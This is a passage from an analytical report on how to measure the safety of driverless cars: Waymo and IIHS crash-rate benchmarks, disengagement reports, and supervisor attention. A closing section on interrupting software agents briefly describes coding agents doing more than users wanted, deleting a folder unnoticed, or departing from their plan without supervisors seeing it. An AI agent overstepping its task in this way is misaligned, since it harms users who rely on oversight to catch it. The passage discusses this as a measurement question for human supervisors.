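The next step is to divide crashes by miles driven under similar conditions. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. Scanlon and colleagues removed freeways and heavy vehicles from both the human crashes and the human mileage. Excluding freeways matters because they have fewer crashes per mile. For passenger vehicles in San Francisco County, the police-reported crash rate was 33 percent higher on surface streets than on all roads combined. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the human benchmarks to freeways for future comparisons.

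San Francisco County shows how the rest of the calculation works. In 2022, 3,426 passenger vehicles were in police-reported injury crashes on its surface streets, over 862 million miles:

3,426 ÷ 862 = 3.98 per million miles

If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, the police know about only 68 percent of them. The researchers therefore divided the number of vehicles in non-fatal injury crashes by 0.68 and left fatal crashes unchanged. This raised the rate to 5.82.

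The 32 percent is a national estimate, and underreporting varies from place to place. Scanlon and colleagues describe a San Francisco project that matched hospital records with police reports. Among people severely injured in motor vehicle crashes, it found no police report for 39 percent of vehicle occupants, 28 percent of pedestrians and 33 percent of cyclists. Waymo does not correct its human serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, so that benchmark may be too low.

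The last adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose that people do 20 percent of their driving downtown, where there are 8 injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where there are 2. The citywide human rate is then 3.2. If robotaxis do half their driving downtown and half in suburbs, people who split their miles the same way would have a rate of 5. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be 50 percent below that rate, but only 22 percent below the citywide one.

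Chen, Scanlon and colleagues developed a way to adjust the human crash rate for where driverless cars drive in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). For its public data, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. When Waymo introduced the adjustment in October 2024, the human benchmark rose by 29 percent for injury crashes and 18 percent for airbag deployments. The adjustment favours Waymo, but it is reasonable because Waymo's passengers tend to travel in dense areas where people crash more often. However, it depends on estimates of human traffic in each cell, and if those are too low, the benchmark will be too high.

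Waymo's current human-driver benchmark for San Francisco, with both corrections, is 6.71 vehicles involved in injury crashes per million miles. The rate for Waymo's own cars is 0.67, so the rate ratio is 0.10.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

The combined results for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta are as follows. All rates are vehicles in crashes per million miles.

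| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts, which implies about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. It calculates 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The serious-injury count could still rise, because a crash needs a police report to be included, and Waymo lists cases without one as unknown. The cars have driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

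The injury result does not depend heavily on the correction for underreporting. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The advantage would disappear only if human drivers reported far more of their injury crashes than Waymo assumes and were also much safer in some way the benchmark misses.

Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between the 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and the 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two cities' human benchmarks, and an error in either benchmark would distort that city's percentage.

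*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of this method, covering 56.7 million miles and dividing crashes into eleven types. These types help explain where the reduction comes from. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 predicted. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a driver can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a light.

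An earlier paper by Kusano's group found an 80 percent lower injury rate after 7.1 million miles. The result has barely changed since then, even as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities. However, Waymo also changed its benchmark during that time.

### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues limited the driverless count to crashes that people would have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents across several companies. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, as well as two with no usable description. This left 736 incidents.

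The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors. They always counted crashes in which an airbag had inflated, and generally excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision.

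Eighty crashes were classified as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, together 22 percent of the total. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes. Waymo was the only company that had published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
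| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The overall rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to support almost any conclusion about the city. The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most miles, while Waymo drove almost a third of its miles in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead would change the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.33.

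The ratio depends more on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. Teoh and colleagues judged 25 of the 64 crashes clearly reportable and included the other 39, which were "maybe" cases, to be cautious. Without those 39, the ratio would be about 0.12. There is some evidence that these judgements were sensible, since police were mentioned in the federal data for 68 percent of the crashes judged reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

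However, the companies' descriptions can leave out important facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. On the same crashes IIHS used, the model labelled 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent in the IIHS study. Across the wider data, it labelled 18 percent of crashes with an inflated airbag as not reportable, because it was given only the descriptions, which did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues also used the separate data field for airbags, so they would have avoided this mistake. Even if they had missed driverless Waymo crashes in proportion to the gap between 21.6 and 26.8 percent, the ratio would rise only to about 0.39.

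The two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and published mileage. Researchers from both organizations also helped to write Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE checklist* (2025), a list of recommended practices for these studies. The agreement between the analyses is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of handling underreporting, but neither analysis could detect a crash that Waymo had failed to report. Such failures are possible. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, entered into a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

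### Two human rates for San Francisco

The human injury rates in the two analyses are fairly similar in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but very different in San Francisco.

| Area | Human injury rate, Waymo | Human injury rate, IIHS | Waymo's estimated reduction | IIHS's estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |

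In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is nearly 1.5 times IIHS's, a difference about the size of the underreporting correction that IIHS did not make. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times IIHS's, and most of the difference comes from geography.

Teoh and colleagues used the San Francisco urbanized area because federal mileage figures were available for it. That area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within San Francisco County during the study. Scanlon and colleagues used the county alone. The following table shows how the human rate rises with each change, and how far below it Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 would be.

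| Human benchmark | Injury rate | Reduction implied by 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Urbanized area, police reports only | 1.27 | 47% |
| San Francisco County, police reports only | 3.98 | 83% |
| County, corrected for unreported injuries | 5.82 | 88% |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also adjusted for place | 6.71 | 90% |

Moving from the wider area to the county triples the human crash rate. The benchmarks also differ in smaller ways, including the years they cover and the IIHS decision to keep all vehicle types. Teoh and colleagues note that the mileage estimates for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

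The 47 percent in the first row understates the reduction because Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes any alleged injury, while the human rate of 1.27 includes only injuries in crashes that police recorded. IIHS also applied a stricter definition to Waymo. Across all the companies it studied, it judged 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes not to be reportable. Its injury rate for Waymo in San Francisco was 0.31, which gives the 76 percent reduction.

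The county is the better match for where Waymo drove, so the IIHS results probably understate the benefit in San Francisco. This also helps explain why the reduction there for all police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent. In 2022, human drivers in the county had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets. The IIHS crash rate for Waymo, 1.56, is 73 percent lower than that, in line with the reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Even 5.86 may be too low, because California police agencies do not have to report crashes without injuries to the state.

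### Cars with nobody inside

Robotaxis often drive empty, for example on the way to their next passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so some of the reduction in injury crashes does not come from better driving.

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was in the Waymo. Jang found a similar pattern across all driverless operators. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14 percent of those where the automated car was empty and 44 percent of those where it was occupied, compared with 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars.

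| Share of crashes with an injury | Driverless | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes | 28.1% | 65.6% | 37.5 points |
| Only those with someone in the driverless car | 43.8% | 65.6% | 21.8 points |

The gap falls by 15.7 points, or 42 percent, so Jang attributes about that share of the apparent difference in severity to empty cars. The 42 percent does not apply to Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes, because it concerns only how often a crash injures someone, and most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes.

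The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of the effect on the injury rate. Of the 64 crashes, 21 involved an injury or had an unknown outcome. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, there would have been about 29 such crashes, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81 to about 74 percent. Using Jang's shares instead would lower it to about 70 percent. Both estimates are uncertain because cars with passengers may take different routes, and drive at different times, than empty cars.

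Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The second point is convincing because crashes with an inflated airbag fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the benefit.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. A correction makes sense for judging the software against a human driver. But for a city that wants fewer injuries, having one fewer person in a car when it crashes is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

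### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang's main study compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars, using crash reports from companies that do not publish their mileage. This comparison does not require mileage, but it cannot show which group crashes more often, because the mix would be the same even if driverless cars had half as many crashes of every type.

The language model sorted each company's crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Of 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, 828 occurred in years covered by the human data. Jang then repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and of driverless operation, and accepted a difference only if it appeared in every version of the comparison.

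Two differences passed this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times the share they did in the human data. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. These ranges use the broader definition of driverless operation, which includes Cruise. Both results fit Waymo's low rates for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the first is less certain. The model identified the crash type correctly in only 74 percent of the cases Jang could check, and there was no good way to check its accuracy for turns across a path.

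Rear-end crashes allow a further comparison. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck among human drivers is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, or about one striking for every eight struck. The ratio could be low because driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them, which would not make them any safer. Jang's data cannot rule this out, but Teoh and colleagues used mileage to compare crash rates. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, and were struck from behind 40 percent less often. The second estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference, but it does not suggest that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often.

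Jang describes a less favourable 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most of these conditions, but they crashed about five times as often as human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and twice as often while turning. The study included cars with a human driver and an assistance system, so it does not directly contradict the results for driverless cars.

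Jang also found two problems in the federal data that can create false differences. In 791 crashes, a tow truck removed only the automated car, and in 159 it removed the other vehicle. Companies often tow a car that cannot resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common among driverless cars. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

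Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and could easily mistake a result about Waymo for one about driverless cars in general.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. In Swiss Re's first comparison of third-party claims, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In a second comparison, which covered about 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

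The larger study also tested whether newer human-driven cars would narrow the gap, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests they might. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's claim rates were 86 percent lower for property damage and 90 percent lower for bodily injury. The newer cars had fewer claims than the human-driven fleet as a whole, but that difference accounts for very little of Waymo's advantage. Driver-assistance systems may have improved since 2021, so a comparison with more recent models would be useful.

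Liability claims are a narrower measure than crashes. A driver who runs into a stationary Waymo is less likely to have a successful claim against it, so claims give more weight to crashes that Waymo may have caused. Waymo's main results count every crash regardless of fault. Both show large reductions, which makes it harder to argue that Waymo looks safe only because of how it counts crashes, or that it avoids being hit but causes more crashes itself.

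### What a crash rate leaves out

Critics of driverless cars also point to problems that may not appear in crash rates, such as cars stopping unexpectedly in the road. Waymo replies that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, even those it reported to NHTSA because the car may have contributed. The comparison would therefore miss a collision between two other drivers steering around a stopped robotaxi. Waymo excludes these crashes to match the police data, which omit vehicles that made no contact, so the human crash rates have the same gap. The omission would favour Waymo only if its cars cause such crashes more often than people do, and the available data do not show whether they do.

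Crash rates also omit harm that occurs without a collision. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance, the delay may harm a patient, but there is no crash to report. Human drivers block ambulances too, but no agency publishes a rate for either group, so the two can't be compared.

Some people question whether Waymo's cars are really autonomous, because they can contact a remote worker for help in unusual situations. Waymo answers that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice. The help does not invalidate the crash comparison, but it means the comparison measures the software and remote staff together. A company that used the same software with fewer or less experienced helpers might not get the same result.

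The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human crashes. Waymo may drive more at night, in which case its human benchmark is too low, or it may perform relatively worse in the dark. Mileage by hour for both groups would distinguish between these explanations.

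Waymo combines every version of its software into one crash rate. This provides more miles, which makes the estimate more precise, and recent versions influence it most because the fleet has grown quickly. But if a new version were worse than the last, the combined rate could take some time to show it, because it would include hundreds of millions of earlier miles. Waymo relies on separate tests before release to detect such problems.

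### Operators that publish no mileage

The favourable results are almost entirely about Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. The study identified 50 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, compared with 89 for Waymo, including its supervised cars. Without mileage, these counts cannot be converted into crash rates, so they do not show which company was safest.

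California is a partial exception because robotaxi companies have reported some of their mileage to state regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these reports to compare crash rates in San Francisco. By then Waymo had reported about one million driverless miles from its pilot service, and Cruise about 750,000 from its pilot and commercial services. The study found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, a much less favourable result than Waymo's recent ones. It covered far fewer miles and earlier software, and it counted crashes of every severity, a rate that is the hardest to compare fairly.

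Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and whether a person was supervising. They also want the federal reports to use the same injury scale and crash types as police data, because reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation had stalled in Congress when Axios reported on the study in July 2026.

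## What supervisors' interventions reveal

Before a driverless car carries passengers alone, its maker usually tests it with a person at the wheel who can take over. For more than a decade, until April 2026, California required companies to report these disengagements. A disengagement shows only that automated driving ended, not that a crash would otherwise have followed. This limits the use of disengagements as an early measure of risk, even though they are much more common than crashes.

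### California's disengagement reports

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as turning off automated driving because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Every company with a testing permit reported once a year each car's monthly mileage, the circumstances of each disengagement, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

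The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). That is about twice the 4.5 million miles the DMV gave for the previous year in *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The DMV warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies, but the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used them that way in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

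| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These disengagement rates do not show that Nuro's cars have become less safe or that Zoox's are three times as safe as Waymo's. Consumer Watchdog called Uber's plan to use Nuro's technology frightening, noting that Nuro's miles per disengagement had fallen from 2,044 the year before. Nuro's cars may have become worse, but they may also have moved to harder routes. Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, but companies do not report disengagements for cars with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so Waymo's test miles may come from newer software or less familiar streets.

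The reports also omit much supervised driving. Goytia (2026) reported in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row. The reporting rule applied only to level 3 and above, so it did not cover the level 2 systems that drivers supervise every day.

The state adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which the department summarized in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed with companies that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are less connected with safety than the other measures it considered. The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's definition was narrower. Given this discrepancy,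 companies could easily have differed on what to count too.

Companies must now report monthly, after a 120-day phase-in. During tests with a driver, they report each "system failure" that leads the driver to take over. During driverless tests, they report each time a car becomes immobilized. They must also report mileage and hard braking, which the state defines as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. One advantage of the braking threshold is that it does not depend on a supervisor's judgement, though braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do.

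The new count of system failures may leave out some important interventions. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. A supervisor may prevent a serious crash when the car misjudges a cyclist's path, but if every sensor and program worked as designed, there is no malfunction to report.

### How the figure can improve without safer software

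In this invented example, a company drives 100,000 test miles a year and never changes its software. Its supervisors intervene 1.6 times per 1,000 miles downtown and 0.4 times per 1,000 miles in the suburbs. In the first year, the company drives half its miles in each area, so supervisors intervene 80 times downtown and 20 times in the suburbs. It then makes three changes, one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
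|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 80 percent of miles are now in the suburbs | 64 | 1,563 |
| Supervisors wait longer, and a quarter of interventions no longer happen | 48 | 2,083 |
| The company stops counting precautionary interventions, a third of the rest | 32 | 3,125 |

Miles per disengagement have more than tripled, but a passenger riding without a supervisor on any given street would face the same risk as before. The easier routes make only the tests safer. Supervisors who wait longer to intervene could make the tests more dangerous, because they have less time to prevent a crash. Conversely, a company with improving software may report more disengagements because it has started testing in harder places.

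Human drivers can score badly on this measure too. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 people who drove cars in Las Vegas from a control station, using screens, pedals and a steering wheel. A safety driver sat in each car and took over if the remote driver broke a traffic rule, departed from an announced manoeuvre or created a danger. Safety drivers intervened 183 times over 14,292 kilometres, or about once every 49 miles, which makes the remote drivers look 13 times worse than Nuro's software. But the remote drivers were still learning a difficult skill, with delayed video and no feeling of the car's motion, and the safety drivers had their own rules for stepping in. Hans and Adamy counted only interventions that followed the remote driver's own errors, and excluded technical faults and other people's mistakes. Those exclusions are sensible in a study of training,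 but they would make an automated car look better than it did under California's old definition.

Interventions became much less frequent over each person's first 400 kilometres, roughly, and then levelled off. Hans, who works at the remote-driving company Vay, and Adamy attribute this to learning, which probably explains much of it. But safety drivers may also have relaxed as they got used to their colleagues. Only 16 of the 25 people contributed data beyond 500 kilometres, and if weaker drivers were more likely to drop out, the average would improve even without any learning.

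### Simulating what would have happened

Supervisors often cannot tell whether an intervention was necessary. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, drivers described taking over because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car to complete a manoeuvre. One said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

Waymo's researchers tried to answer this question for their test drives in the Phoenix area in 2019, and published the results in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They examined each disengagement as follows:

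1. They gave Waymo's software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated where it would have driven. They used the version that had been running at the time, because engineers had improved later versions using these same events.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
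3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The data covered 6.1 million miles with a supervisor and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The cars had 20 contacts of any kind with a vehicle or person. In the simulations, 27 more contacts would have occurred if supervisors had not intervened, and 2 of the real ones would have been somewhat worse. Driving without supervisors would have raised the total from 20 to 47. This is a direct estimate of how much risk removing the supervisor adds when the software is the same, which crash records alone cannot provide.

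Supervisors prevented some types of crash much more than others. Of 15 angled collisions, in which vehicles cross or turn into each other's paths, 14 happened only in simulation. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real, and in nearly all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A supervisor can brake for a driver who fails to give way but can do little about one approaching from behind. An analyst who looked only at the real crashes would have concluded that Waymo's cars had almost no trouble at intersections. None of the 47 real and simulated contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, but 8 were serious enough to inflate an airbag in at least one vehicle, and 5 of those were simulated.

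The total is about 7.6 contacts per million miles, close to the 7.4 crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues later found for Waymo's driverless cars. The similarity is encouraging for the method but may be a coincidence, since the later figure comes from newer software, several more cities and a slightly different definition of a crash.

More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The 29 that did were less than 0.1 percent of the total, so there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every time automated driving ended, whatever the reason, so this figure is not comparable with the ones it reported to California. Because so few disengagements led to contact, we can learn little about crashes from a raw count of them.

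The simulations also need to be very accurate. If just one in a thousand of the disengagements that the researchers considered harmless would really have led to a contact, they missed about as many contacts as they found. The simulations' accuracy depends heavily on the models of other road users, which Waymo keeps private. These models produce a single response to each situation, although real people react at different speeds. In one simulation, a driver was travelling the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. The Waymo car stopped, but the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour because the researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. If the driver had swerved, there might have been no crash.

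The sensor data also become less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the real one, because the real sensors recorded the street from a different position. The simulations covered only a few seconds, long enough to detect an immediate collision but not a car that gets stuck a minute later.

### Supervisors who stop paying attention

Supervisors who stop watching the road also stop intervening, so inattention can make the disengagement figures look better until there is a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the supervisor had been distracted by a phone and failed to monitor the road. The supervisor was in the driver's seat throughout, so a report that listed only the test's safeguards would have described the car as supervised.

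Some supervisors react badly even when they know they have to take over. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* describes an experiment in which every participant received a sound and a visual warning when the automation failed, but half reported not seeing the visual one. More than three quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking, and a third of those drivers believed afterwards that they had braked. Drivers aged 55 and over performed best, so the problem was not limited to people with slower reactions. Taking over can be harder on the road, because a car that does not recognize its own mistake gives no warning.

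Recognizing danger without a warning is difficult for people even when watching is their only task. For *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 video clips that drivers had posted online of automated cars drifting, braking sharply, changing lanes dangerously or breaking a traffic rule. They asked more than 400 people to watch clips and assess the risk. About two thirds did not recognize the danger before the incident. The paper calls these systems level 3, but it describes the driver's job as monitoring, which makes them level 2 on SAE's scale.

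People watching the clips could not look around or feel the car move, which probably made the danger harder to notice. But they had been asked to judge the risk and only had to concentrate for half a minute, while a real supervisor may have to watch for an hour in which nothing happens. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the catch rate of supervisors on the road.

Studies of people's daily driving suggest that attention declines with partial automation (level 2). In 2024, IIHS reported that Volvo drivers were more likely to use their phones or do other things while the automation was on. Tesla drivers learned to fit other activities between the car's attention reminders. More frequent reminders might help, but the Tesla result suggests that drivers can learn to comply with them without watching the road much more.

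### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Partial automation could still prevent crashes if it made fewer mistakes than drivers or left them less tired. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for such an effect in insurance claims and police reports for Nissan and BMW cars. Crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking were associated with fewer crashes, but there was no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced crashes further.

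Partial automation may still have an effect that this result does not show. Claims data usually show which equipment a car has but not whether it was on, and people use these systems for only some of their driving. If a system were on during the driving that would normally produce 10 percent of a car's crashes, and it prevented half of those, total crashes would fall by only 5 percent. Differences between people who buy the feature and people who do not could easily hide a decrease of that size, and could also hide an increase. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a computer and an attentive person together are much safer than a person alone, unless people using these systems are often inattentive.

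Federal crash reports cannot settle the question either. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analysed 2,380 records from 2021 to July 2024, of which Tesla had filed more than any other company. But the records do not include the miles driven with each system on, and manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data automatically learn of crashes that others miss. Tesla's report count is therefore weak evidence about its crash rate.

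Robotaxis with an employee aboard are a closer match for the driverless services because they do the same work. Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. The news site Electrek reported in February 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis there had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million miles. Waymo's cars, operating without a supervisor, had 7.4 reported crashes of all kinds per million miles. That is less than half of Tesla's rate, even though Waymo's figure counts crashes under the older, broader federal reporting rule.

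Fourteen crashes is a small sample, and Tesla did not publish the mileage needed for an exact calculation. Because the comparison is between two companies, it does not show that the monitors made Tesla's cars less safe, and they may well have prevented other crashes. It does suggest that having a person aboard is a poor guide to how safe a robotaxi is compared with another company's. The earlier finding that California's test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as ordinary drivers is consistent with this.

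### Remote assistance and remote driving

A car with no one in the driver's seat may still be driven by a person remotely. California's new rules define a remote driver as a person outside the driver's seat who performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it encounters a situation it cannot manage, and can change its goals, but the car continues to drive itself. For example, if a car has stopped at a blocked road, an assistant might tell it to take another route, while a remote driver would steer it around the obstruction.

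For measuring the effect of autonomy, the difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters more than whether anyone is in the car. In remote driving, a person operates the car from a distance, with the added problems of delayed video and a connection that can fail, so its crashes belong in the human-operated total. Remote assistance is harder to classify because the assistant does not check every action, as an ordinary supervisor would, but does contribute to some of the car's decisions. If an assistant wrongly confirms that a junction is clear and the car then enters it and crashes, the crash results from both the assistant's advice and the car's own driving.

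The word "driverless" covers different amounts of human involvement. A company with one remote assistant for every two cars and a company with one for every fifty could both use it. A crash rate measures the software and the remote staff together. To separate them, researchers would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait for an answer, and how often the answer is wrong.

California will collect some of this information. A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars must describe what triggers a request for help, how it trains its remote staff, and the average and maximum communication delay. The California DMV originally proposed that remote assistants need individual permits, as remote drivers do, but it dropped the idea because assistants do not perform the driving task. That distinction is reasonable in law but less useful for estimating risk, because an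 assistant's advice can cause a crash even if the assistant never controls the car.

### Interrupting a software agent

The closest software counterpart to the disengagement reports is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people use Claude Code. One of its measures is turn length, the time the agent works before it stops. The median is about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This shows that some people let the agent work for longer, but not whether it did more damage in that time.

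Anthropic also measured how often users interrupt the agent while it is working. New users did so in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the two groups supervise, which is more plausible than the agent being almost twice as dangerous for experienced users. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent approve its own actions in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice as often as new users, and step in when they see something going wrong.

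Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with accidents. In about a third of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In about a sixth, the agent was too slow or was doing more than they wanted. Other users already had what they needed or preferred to do the next step themselves. Some of these interruptions may have prevented overreach, but a count of interruptions does not show which ones prevented accidents.

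A lack of interruptions does not show that an agent is operating safely. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, while its user is reading email. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who supervise this way may fail to interrupt an agent because they do not notice that it has departed from its plan.

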